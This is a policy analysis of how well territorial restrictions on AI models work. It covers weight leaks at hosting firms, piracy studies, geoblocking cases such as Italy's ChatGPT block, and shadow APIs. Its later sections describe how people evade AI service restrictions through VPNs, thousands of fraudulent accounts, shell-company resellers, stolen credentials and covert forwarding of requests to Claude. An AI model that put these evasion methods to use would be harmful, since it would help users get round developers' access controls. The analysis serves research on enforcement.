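Two incidents in 2026 came closer. In April, Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that users had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, a model with restricted access. "Leaked" in the headline refers to this access, not to a copy of the model's weights.

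The other involved Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October an intruder used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks confirmed this in November, about a month after it first disclosed the breach.

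The case shows that a model can be exposed through a company its owner has hired, though an incomplete model may be of little use to a thief. It could be an unfinished fine-tune of an open model that anyone can download, and nothing in the reports suggests that the intruder took a leading developer's closed weights. In a second intrusion at Fireworks, attackers hit a third-party cloud provider on 23 October and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines the next day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A customer could have vetted Fireworks thoroughly without ever hearing of that provider.

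### Copies in foreign data centres

Developers often put closed weights in other countries themselves. Users get faster responses from a nearby data centre, some customers must keep their data in their own country, and electricity or building permits may be easier to get abroad. Each site that runs the model needs a complete working copy of the weights, so containment then depends on local security.

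An extra site adds staff, suppliers and equipment that somebody could bribe, trick or tamper with. A foreign site also adds a government that may be able to enter the building or compel local employees to cooperate. One weak site can add more risk than several strong ones combined. For illustration, if a developer has five domestic sites, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing the weights, its total yearly risk is about 0.5%. Adding one foreign site with a 2% chance raises the total to about 2.5%.

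How much risk a country adds depends on who owns and guards the site, what the country's courts can order and how interested its spies are. A well-run site in a friendly country could be safer than a carelessly run one at home. The developer can also put only older or less capable models at foreign sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping weights in a small number of places, perhaps the data centre that trained the model and a few others, mainly so that inspectors could monitor how people use the model. Fewer sites would also give thieves fewer targets. The paper adds that security against the most capable states could take many years to build.

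Better hardware might eventually make foreign sites safer. Some processors can already keep data encrypted except inside a protected area, which makes it harder for the building's owner to read the weights. *AI Security Priorities* proposes stronger hardware protection where these areas are not secure enough. Until that protection exists, a developer that places its best model abroad is trusting the site's operator with the file, even if the contract covers only hosting.

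### Whether a leaked file is any use

The models that Meta keeps out of the EU can run on personal computers, so the common objection that a stolen or leaked model is useless without the machines to run it does not apply to them. Willison (2024), in *Ollama*, gave the size of the smaller Llama 3.2 vision model as 7.9 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The larger one was 55 GB and probably needed about 88 GB of memory, which an expensive desktop computer can provide.

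The objection has more force for the biggest models of 2026. To answer at a useful speed, a machine generally has to hold all the weights in the fast memory attached to its AI processors, with some room left for the conversation. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.5 397B A17B FP8 dynamic* is a compressed version of a 397-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and its instructions spread it over four processors. At 8 bits per parameter, the arithmetic is:

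397 × 10⁹ parameters × 1 byte = 397 GB

397 GB ÷ 4 processors ≈ 99 GB each

That is more than the 80 GB on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI processor of 2023, so the four processors must be a type with more memory.

Kimi K3 needs far more of this memory. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors has about 1.44 terabytes, slightly less than the size of K3's files, so the model needs 16 B200s or a B300 server. Few individuals own such a machine. Cloud companies and large AI developers have many, and some governments, universities and big companies have at least a few.

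Many more people can rent the hardware than buy it. At an illustrative price of $5 per processor per hour, 16 processors cost $80 an hour, $640 for an eight-hour day, or about $700,000 for a full year. A small company could afford a few days of testing, and a bank or a ministry could afford the year. The cloud company might ask questions about an obviously stolen model, but it would have less reason to ask about an open one, and it may not look at what its customers run.

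Users can also run a large model more cheaply if they accept worse performance. They can compress it further, or keep part of it in ordinary computer memory and wait longer for each answer. This may be good enough for someone who wants a few hundred answers, though not for a business with thousands of customers.

One company with a suitable server can run a leaked model and offer it as an app to everyone in the country, so most users don't need the hardware themselves. Hardware then limits how many people can use the model at once. Serving millions would take thousands of processors, so a chip shortage could hold back mass use long after the weights arrived. The shortage would do much less to stop a single well-funded laboratory from studying the model, retraining it or using its answers to train a smaller one.

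Criminals often avoid the hardware problem by stealing access instead of weights. Greig reports that Google's security researchers found groups that hijack companies' accounts with AI services and resell the access. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day.

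## What piracy of software, films and games shows

Developers have been publishing powerful models for only a few years, and nobody counts the people who use them without a licence. Software, film and game companies have fought unlicensed copying for decades, and economists have measured some of their attempts carefully. All of these companies tried to control files that anyone could copy, though only some of their limits were territorial, because most of the companies wanted to be paid and did not mind where the buyer lived.

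### Unlicensed software by country

Copyright law forbids unlicensed copying of commercial software in nearly every country, but compliance varies widely. BSA's *Software Management* (2018) estimates that 37% of the software installed on personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed. Its national estimates ranged from 15% in the United States to 90% in Libya.

| Place | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 19% | 15% |
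| Japan | 21% | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 21% |
| European Union | 33% | 28% |
| South Korea | 40% | 32% |
| Russia | 63% | 62% |
| China | 77% | 66% |
| Vietnam | 81% | 74% |
| Venezuela | 88% | 89% |
| World | 42% | 37% |

The four territories that MiniMax excludes from its H3 licence (the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US) all have piracy rates below the world average. A licence exclusion may therefore be more effective there than it would be in China, where US developers and officials most want limits to work.

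BSA cannot count illegal copies directly. Its research partner, the market analysis firm IDC, estimates how many programs people installed and subtracts the ones they acquired legally:

installed programs = computers that received software × programs per computer

legal programs = software sales ÷ average price

unlicensed rate = (installed − legal) ÷ installed

IDC takes the number of programs per computer from a survey of more than 22,500 people in 32 countries. For countries it has not surveyed, it uses figures from similar ones.

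IDC's estimate of the piracy rate is sensitive to the average price it uses. If people installed 100 programs and IDC calculated that 63 were legal, its estimated piracy rate would be 37%. If the average price it used was 10% too high, the true number of legal programs would be about 69 and the true rate would be 31%.

BSA also has an interest in a high figure. It describes itself as the "leading advocate for the global software industry before governments", and it uses the report to ask governments for better enforcement. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, reported that experts had questioned how BSA's study extended its results to countries outside the survey. The broad ranking of countries is probably more reliable than any single number, since a wrong price is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Japan and Vietnam.

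The worldwide rate of unlicensed software fell by two percentage points between 2015 and 2017. IDC attributes about 60% of the drop to better compliance and some of the rest to falling PC sales. On these figures, copyright law has slowly reduced copying, but most software in much of the world is still unlicensed.

### Films that open later abroad

Film studios used to stagger their releases by territory. They opened a film in the United States and brought it to other countries weeks later, because prints were expensive, foreign cinemas had fewer screens and the stars could promote it in only one place at a time. In Italy, Poland and Turkey the typical wait was eight weeks or more. Pirated copies usually appeared online within a week of the US release, and people anywhere could download them.

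In *Reel Piracy*, Danaher and Waldfogel (2012) used these release gaps to estimate how much revenue films lost to piracy. They collected weekend box-office revenue for 678 Hollywood films in 17 countries from July 2003 to July 2006, as BitTorrent spread. Films that open late in a country may earn less there for reasons other than piracy, for example because distributors release films first where they expect to earn most. Danaher and Waldfogel therefore tested whether the drop in revenue associated with a delay grew as BitTorrent spread, and whether it grew more for science fiction and action films, which people pirated most.

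In 2003–04, a film of any genre lost about 1.2% of its takings abroad for each week it opened after its US release. In 2005–06, most films lost 1.9% a week, while science fiction and action films lost 3.2%. Danaher and Waldfogel treated the difference of 1.3 percentage points as the effect of piracy and applied it to every film. By that estimate, films in the 16 countries outside the US earned $3.28 billion at weekends in 2005 and would have earned nearly $3.52 billion without piracy before the local release, a loss of about 7%.

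Calling 7% a lower bound seems a little confident. For films outside the two heavily pirated genres, the weekly penalty rose by only 0.7 points, so 1.3 may be too high for them.

The release gap did not stop or even delay copying, and may have encouraged it. Danaher and Waldfogel found no clear sign that piracy reduced takings in the US, although their test there was weaker. They suggest that Americans who were willing to pay could go to the cinema, while people abroad had no legal way to watch. McKenzie and Walls (2013) studied downloads in Australia and also found that the gap was a key contributor to piracy early in a film's run, though they judged the loss to cinemas relatively small. Studios have since given up much of the limit, cutting the average gap from 10.5 weeks in 2004 to 4 weeks in 2010.

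A European who wanted Llama 3.2's vision model in 2024 was in a similar position to an Italian filmgoer in 2005, except that Meta had not promised a later release. If the film results also apply to model weights, refusing to supply a territory at all creates some of the demand for unlicensed copies.

### Blocking one pirate site or many

British courts have repeatedly ordered internet providers to block pirate websites. The blocks made the files harder for people in the UK to reach but left them online. A download gate has roughly the same effect.

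Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, compared three rounds of blocking: one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, in May 2012; 19 sites in November 2013; and 53 sites in November 2014. To measure the effects, they compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had hardly used them. The growth of Netflix might affect both groups, but a block should mostly affect the heavy users. For 2014 they had the browsing records of 24,620 people over seven months. For the earlier rounds they had only averages for ten groups of users, so those results are less certain.

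All three rounds cut visits to the blocked sites by 80% or more, but what people did instead differed. In 2012 the heaviest users cut their monthly visits to The Pirate Bay from 231 to 12, while their visits to similar unblocked sites rose from 80 to 103. Some also turned to VPNs, services that can hide a user's location. The block produced no lasting increase in the use of paid legal services.

After the 2014 round, affected users visited paid services 7% to 12% more than they otherwise would have. They also visited the remaining pirate sites less, but those visits had already been falling slightly before the block, and no claim is made in the study about the size of the effect. The 2013 round produced a similar rise in legal use, but only some kinds of piracy fell.

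Danaher and colleagues explain this by the effort it takes to find and learn to use a new site. When one site disappears, most of its users already know another. After 53 have disappeared, finding a working site free of malicious software takes longer, and a subscription starts to look easier.

In an earlier version of the paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed that their research programme received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, and said they had worked without any oversight. The film industry would presumably have preferred them to find that the Pirate Bay block worked too, which is some reason to trust the researchers.

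A review of piracy studies suggests that taking pirated files offline works better than removing links to them. When the US government shut down Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, digital film revenue rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. When Kino.to, a German site that only linked to files elsewhere, was closed, new sites replaced it and legal viewing did not increase. Enforcement also has to continue for its effects to last. A Swedish law that made it easier to take pirates to court raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales returned to normal as enforcement slackened.

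Meta's gate covers only its own pages, so users can quickly find other copies by searching, as they could after the Pirate Bay block. If Hugging Face and Ollama gated every copy at the same time, the result might be closer to that of 2014, at least for casual users.

### Copy protection for games

Game publishers can try to delay copying instead. Many pay for Denuvo, software that stops a game from running if someone has tampered with it. A hacker who wants to share the game must first defeat, or "crack", the protection. McNally (2026) recalls in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* that without such protection, a big new game could be on private piracy sites within minutes of its release.

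The economist William Volckmann examined 86 Denuvo games that came out on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), the cost of a crack depended heavily on its date:

| When hackers cracked the game | Estimated loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
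| Six weeks after release | 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes that Volckmann had no sales figures and estimated them from user reviews and player counts, so the percentages are approximate. He also looked for features that made an early crack more likely, but heise online's *Games* reported that neither price nor user ratings explained it, so a publisher can't tell in advance how long a game will go uncracked.

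Denuvo's copy protection has recently been delaying hackers for less time. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reported that hackers cracked six well-known Denuvo games in about a day in September 2026. Most were old, so the publishers probably lost little. But a hacker called voices38 had needed only a month to crack Pragmata, a new game, and someone broke the protection on a new LEGO Batman game almost as soon as it came out.

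Until then, pirates had depended almost entirely on voices38 for cracks that removed the protection. When so few people can make such cracks, a lawsuit against one of them could matter. Denuvo sued voices38 that month over cracks for 26 games, though it did not yet know the cracker's identity, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Sobiraj (2026) reported in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that a group called DenuvOwO then announced it was stopping. voices38 said they would carry on, according to GamesRadar+'s *Facing lawsuit from Denuvo, pirate who cracked the anti-piracy tool*.

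Volckmann's results are the best evidence here that delay alone can be valuable. Twelve weeks is enough for a game because most people who will ever pay full price have done so by then. AI models become outdated quickly, so a delay of a few months can be worth a lot to their developers too. Delay helps less against some dangers. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a copy that arrived a year late would be just as useful for that unless defences had improved.

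Anti-tamper software like Denuvo, which protects games, would be hard to apply to open weights. A game is a program, so it can check whether someone has altered it and stop itself from running. A weight file is a list of numbers, so it can't run a check itself, and the free programs that read it don't run one either.

### How far the comparison holds

The people in these studies were mostly consumers, and many of them would pay if piracy became awkward enough. The 2014 blocks worked partly because people could use Netflix instead. A territorial limit on a model removes the legal option as well as the easy copy, so a European who gives up on Llama 4 has to choose another model or go without. Open models like Alibaba's Qwen are available under permissive licences, so switching may not be much of a hardship, and many people probably do it. But if the excluded model is far better than the alternatives,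 the film results suggest that more people will look for a copy.

A government or a rival laboratory is more like voices38 than like the people who download the cracks, because it has skilled staff and can spend months getting a single copy. None of the British blocks was meant to stop such an opponent, and their average effect on 24,620 internet users is very little evidence of how it would fare against them. Even the 88% fall in visits to blocked sites in 2014 would not matter to an opponent that needs to get through only once.

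The comparison with piracy is less discouraging for developers of large models, because most people lack the hardware to run them. Anyone with a computer can watch a pirated film. In the mid-2000s, a compressed film took up about 700 megabytes. The smaller Llama 3.2 vision model is the size of only 11 such films, so film piracy is a reasonable guide to how it spreads. Kimi K3 is the size of about 2,200, and most people could use an unlicensed copy only through someone with a suitable server, much as they watch films on pirate streaming sites. There would be fewer of these services than downloaders, and they would be easier to find and block.

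Companies are easier to deter than consumers, though fear of audits may not be the main reason. In BSA's survey of 2,300 IT managers in 23 countries, 54% named lower security risks as a top benefit of keeping software properly licensed, 43% named less legal risk and only 19% named less disruption from audits. This ranking fits the message of BSA's report, which stresses the danger of malicious software throughout. Workers also do not always know the rules, since 54% of the managers had a written policy on licensed software but only 35% of workers knew of one.

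A company that sells software also has a reason to pay for audits, since each unlicensed copy it finds may lead to a sale. Meta gives Llama away and does not want European licensees for its newest models, so it would gain little from looking for unlicensed copies in Europe.

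## Blocking users by location, and the record under data-protection law

A company that hosts its model can refuse requests that seem to come from a country it has excluded. But it has to infer each user's location from a few signals, all of which are sometimes wrong.

### How a service guesses where someone is

Services usually infer a visitor's location from their internet (IP) address, the number to which the service sends its replies. Network operators hold these numbers in ranges, and several companies publish databases that assign a location to each range. A service looks up each visitor's address and blocks visitors whose addresses are assigned to countries on its list.

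A user's IP address shows where their connection joins the public internet, which is usually the country they are in. Someone who uses a VPN appears to be wherever the VPN's server is. A traveller whose phone is roaming may appear to be in their home country, because many operators route roaming traffic through it.

Country lookups are accurate for ordinary connections. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four databases against 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. The errors were concentrated in certain groups, such as people near borders and satellite users. Two of the databases placed 167 satellite observations from Fiji in the United States. The test left out addresses that seemed to belong to VPNs or that several sites shared, so the error rate for all internet traffic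 is probably higher.

The databases are much worse at finding a place within a country. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. That hardly matters for a ban covering the whole of Italy, but it could matter a lot for a law that applies in one US state. (Most of the mobile data came from schools in poorer countries, so American phones may be easier to locate.)

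When people open an account or pay, a company can also check other signals:

| Signal | What it establishes | Wrongly admits | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Where the connection joins the public internet | Resident of the blocked country on a VPN | Employee abroad whose firm routes traffic through an office in the blocked country |
| Phone number | Country of the operator that issued it | Resident who kept a foreign number | Emigrant who kept the old number |
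| Payment card | Country of the bank that issued it | Resident with a foreign bank account | Emigrant who still banks at home |
| App-store country | Country on the user's store account | New arrival with an account from elsewhere | Emigrant who never updated the account |

None of these signals establishes nationality or domicile, the test in Meta's licence.

A strict service could require all four signals to point to a permitted country. A resident of the blocked country would then need four foreign signals instead of one, but a single misleading signal would be enough to exclude a lawful user. Suppose that each check wrongly refuses 1% of lawful users, and that the errors are independent:

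share of lawful users refused = 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

The service would refuse about 390,000 of 10 million lawful users, compared with 100,000 if it used one check. The real figure would probably be lower, because the errors overlap. An emigrant who kept an old phone number may well have kept an old bank card too. For the same reason, extra checks do less to stop people with strong ties abroad, who may already have several foreign signals.

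### Italy's block of ChatGPT

The best-studied block of an AI service began on 30 March 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) describes its objections, which included false information in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of an age check on a service meant for people over 13. The Garante also saw no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train the model.

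The order took effect on receipt, and OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Fortune (2023) put the maximum fine at €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever was higher.

The Garante restricted only the use of data, and OpenAI chose to comply by geoblocking. By the next day, visitors with Italian internet addresses were seeing a notice that OpenAI had disabled ChatGPT at the Garante's request. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, later reproduced the notice. DT Next reported that OpenAI also promised refunds to users in Italy who had bought a subscription in March.

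On 12 April the Garante set out its conditions for lifting the order: a clear privacy notice, a way for people to correct or erase false information about themselves, a right to object to the use of their data for training, and an age gate (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after a four-week suspension.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the sudden block to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. They collected the public activity of more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared the last four days of March before the block was announced (27–30 March) with the first four working days after it (3–6 April). To remove anything that affected all four countries, they subtracted the change elsewhere from the change in Italy:

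effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

They found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to do some productive work on each of the first two working days, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down or because it had been distracting them. The effect then shrank. The clearest harm was to routine work. The chance that a user closed an "issue", a reported bug or task, on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%.

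An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), used data on about 8,200 people. It estimated that Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release software for two working days, then recovered. The 2024 paper replaces that version, so the 50% figure is weak evidence. But *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that productivity among Italian users fell, by 8.7% immediately after the block. The findings therefore conflict on whether the block hurt programmers overall.

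Even a firm finding that the block had no effect on Italian programmers' work would not show that they got around it. They may have kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, but it's also possible that ChatGPT didn't help them much in early 2023. Or they may have used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology and stayed available in Italy throughout the block.

Searches give more direct evidence that people tried to get round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what search interest in Italy would have been without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52.2 points above that estimate. The gap faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points over the week. The index measures search interest relative to its peak, so 52.2 points is a big jump but does not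 mean that half of Italians, or half of ChatGPT's users, looked for a VPN.

The researchers also found that ordinary use of Tor, a free network that hides users' IP addresses, hardly changed. Use of Tor's "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for a firewall to recognise, rose by about 9.4% over the week.

They had no daily figures for VPN use, and searches alone can't show whether people got around the block. Searches could have fallen because Italians had found a VPN or because they had given up. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, so the block may have held better in offices than at home.

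The Garante wanted OpenAI to change how it handled data, which did not require keeping every Italian off ChatGPT. By this standard the block worked well. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with producing, within weeks, a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age-verification system. The threat of losing a large market seems to have mattered more than how well the block kept users out.

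The Garante had less success punishing OpenAI. It fined the company €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the court ruled on a single point about jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

OpenAI closed its whole chatbot to Italian visitors, whereas DeepSeek removed only its app, and the difference mattered both in law and in practice.

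The Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025, days after the company's R1 model had made its app a worldwide success. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. Customers who looked for the app saw that it was unavailable in their country, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek cannot be accessed on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*.

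When the Garante checked on 30 January, the website still worked from Italy and people with accounts could still log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was plainly offering a service to people in Italy, so the GDPR did apply. That day it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data immediately. It objected, among other things, that DeepSeek stored the data in China without the required safeguards, had no representative in the EU, and provided its privacy policy only in English.

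DeepSeek's website stayed open to Italians despite the Garante's order. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, Italy's competition authority questioned the chatbot while investigating whether DeepSeek properly warned users about false answers. AGCM (2025) quotes the chatbot's reply to "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"). Six days later, the authority accepted DeepSeek's promise to add warnings in Italian and to show Italian terms of use to visitors with Italian internet addresses. The warnings were to appear when someone typed in Italian, which is an even looser signal of location than an internet address, since many Swiss people also type in Italian.

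One Italian regulator had therefore told DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, while another, the competition authority, was getting it to adapt its chatbot for them. The competition authority called the translated terms the first national customisation of DeepSeek's site. AGCM (2026) announced that the Italian warnings were in place by 30 April 2026.

In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum described the Garante's order as a "continuing ban" that had "effectively excluded" DeepSeek from Italy. The ban may still be legally in force, but the claim of exclusion is hard to reconcile with a working website with Italian warnings.

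South Korea's regulator asked for less. DeepSeek's app was removed from the country's app stores on the evening of 15 February 2025 while the company worked with the authorities on privacy problems (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025). The website remained available. According to Asia Business Daily, the suspension covered only new downloads, and the regulator advised people who already had the app or used the website not to enter personal information.

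The app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks later. Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reported the regulator's finding that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched in South Korea. To return, DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations.

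In both countries, removing the app mostly affected people who had not yet installed it. Most of the keenest users may already have had it, since it had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). Neither action stopped anyone from using the chatbot in a browser.

Neither action affected the weights, which DeepSeek had published under a permissive licence. A hospital in Turin could still download R1 and run it on its own servers. Microsoft had begun offering R1 on its cloud service the day before the Garante's order.

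If the aim had been to keep R1's abilities out of Italy, these copies would have defeated it. But the regulators' main worry was what DeepSeek did with people's data. A hospital that runs the model itself sends nothing to DeepSeek, so from a privacy regulator's point of view the downloaded copy is a safer alternative, and the real leak is the website. (The hospital still has to follow the GDPR when it puts patients' records into the model.)

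### News sites that shut out Europeans

Many American newspapers blocked European users, which DeepSeek had only said it was doing. The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Rather than change how their websites tracked readers, some publishers refused all visitors with European internet addresses.

Joseph O'Connor, a British web developer, kept a list of US news sites that were unavailable in Europe. The list had passed 1,000 sites by August 2018, according to Nieman Lab's *More than 1,000 U.S. news sites are still unavailable in Europe, two months after GDPR took effect* (2018). About a third of the 100 largest US newspapers, including the Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times, were blocking Europeans.

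The block made commercial sense for a local paper. European readers brought in little advertising money, and serving them meant paying to comply with the law or risking a large fine. As with Meta's exclusion of EU developers, it did not matter much if a few Europeans got in anyway.

O'Connor's list counts the publishers that withdrew. It doesn't show how many Europeans noticed or got around the blocks. Most Europeans probably read the same national news elsewhere. Local news is harder to replace, and Americans abroad were among the people who wanted it most. Because the blocks went by location, a Chicagoan working in Milan for a year lost access to the Chicago Tribune, while an Italian living in Chicago could still read it.

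### Where users went after age-verification laws

US laws on pornography give a better idea of what people do when a site blocks them. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws requiring adult sites to verify visitors' ages, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub, one of the largest such sites, responded by blocking all visitors from most of these states. It was blocking visitors from 23 states and two countries, according to a February 2026 news report cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026).

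In Louisiana, the first state to require pornography sites to verify ages, Pornhub checked users' ages instead of blocking them. Its owner, Aylo, said traffic there then fell by about 80%. If that is right, at most about a fifth of the previous traffic came from people who complied. Aylo campaigns against these laws and has an interest in reporting a large drop, but even half that drop would mean that many adults entitled to use the site preferred not to show identification.

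Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google search data to compare states that had passed age-verification laws with weighted combinations of states that had not. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%. Searches for XVideos, a large site that did not check ages, rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%.

These percentages have different starting points, so adding them up does not show how many people gave up. A 23.6% rise in VPN searches could represent far fewer people than a 48.1% rise in searches for a very popular website. Search data also excludes anyone who types in a web address directly. Still, switching sites appears to have been the more common response.

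Italians who lost access to ChatGPT in 2023 had fewer good alternatives than later users, which may be one reason VPN searches jumped so sharply. By 2026 there were many capable chatbots, so blocking one would probably send more people to its competitors. That shift might satisfy a data-protection regulator, if the competitors follow the rules, but not a government that wants to keep a particular AI capability out of the country.

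Geoblocking works best on people who are only mildly curious about a product. If a company stops advertising in a country, removes its app from the stores there and refuses local bank cards, most of these people will never use the product. The company loses sales, but it can show a regulator exactly what it did and when. These measures do little to stop a determined person or laboratory, and US developers that bar users in China have to worry about both.

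Companies could make their blocks stricter by refusing traffic from known VPN servers, but many do not. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites from places without age-verification laws and found only one that appeared to detect VPNs. Two others checked ages everywhere, so they did not need to know where users were.

Blocking VPNs also shuts out people who aren't evading anything. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) points out that employees commonly use them to connect to their company's systems. If OpenAI had blocked all VPN connections to ChatGPT in April 2023, it would have kept out more Italians, but also workers in the United States whose employers required them to use a VPN.

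## Resold access and training on a restricted model's answers

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of places where people may use their hosted models, and refuse service everywhere else. China, Russia and Iran are on neither list. OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell its API from unsupported countries (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) cites national security as the reason the company does not sell Claude in China.

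### Where a customer is and who owns it

Since September 2025, Anthropic's regional ban has also covered companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions.

Location and ownership tests can give different results. A Shanghai firm's subsidiary in Singapore passes the location test but fails the ownership test, and an American-owned factory in Shanghai does the reverse. A Chinese citizen with a personal account in Toronto passes both, because neither depends on nationality.

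The two tests also need different evidence. A developer can guess where a customer is from the internet address behind each request, but the request doesn't show who owns the customer. Anthropic has to learn that from company registers, from the customer or by investigating, and the answer may depend on how it measures ownership. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up in London. Multiplying the two shares gives 36%, which is under the limit. But the Chinese firm controls the holding company, which controls the start-up, so a test based on control would exclude the start-up.

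An ownership test therefore works best on companies that use their real names. A large Chinese group's Singapore office has contracts and auditors, so it would find it awkward to keep using Claude against the rules. If a customer lies about who it is, the test only gives Anthropic grounds to close the account once it discovers the lie.

Some Chinese developers hid who they were, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). Moonshot used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Most appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a simple location test would have let those accounts in. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

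### What resellers deliver

People who can't open an account can use a shadow API, an unofficial service that resells access to a hosted model, including in places where the developer does not offer it. The reseller is supposed to pass each question to the model and send back the answer.

Zhang and colleagues looked for these services in the public code of AI researchers. They started with papers from two large 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with code, 92 had projects that used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that sent requests to the same web addresses, collected any new addresses, and repeated the search until they found nothing new.

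The researchers found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of these papers. Most of the authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

This method misses everyone who doesn't publish code, so the total number of users could be far higher. Some users may have been avoiding high prices rather than a regional ban, since shadow APIs tend to charge less than the developers do. Although a ban would normally make access more expensive, resellers can undercut the official price partly because many pay with stolen cards or use credentials stolen from other companies, as Anthropic describes.

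Resellers can also save money by answering with a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues checked for this on 24 endpoints, covering eight models on each of three popular services. They used a fingerprint test, which puts carefully chosen questions to a model and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three gave answers that were suspiciously far from the official model's.

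Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's own API, but about 37% through the three resellers. Safety tests were unreliable because some endpoints produced nearly twice as much harmful output as the official model and others produced less.

Technical faults can change a model's answers, so a failed test does not prove that the reseller swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues treated a result as evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matched a particular other model, and they did not extend their findings to the other 14 services. Two of the eight models were DeepSeek's, which people in China can use without a reseller. The 45.83% is therefore only a rough guide to how often a buyer in a barred country gets the wrong model.

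Still, a regional ban that fails to stop sales can greatly reduce what people get for their money. A student in Shanghai who pays for GPT-5 may get a much weaker model and never notice. Complaining would be difficult, since unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished the paper.

A large AI developer is harder to cheat because it can run fingerprint tests itself. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found were sending requests to the real Claude, so the developers behind them were getting the answers they wanted.

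Some people in China also received Claude's answers without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while telling customers they were using Kimi. One of these customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military according to Anthropic, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek also forwarded requests, including some from an IT operator handling data from a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry. Neither Anthropic nor these users knew that it was giving hosted access to some of the people it most wanted to exclude.

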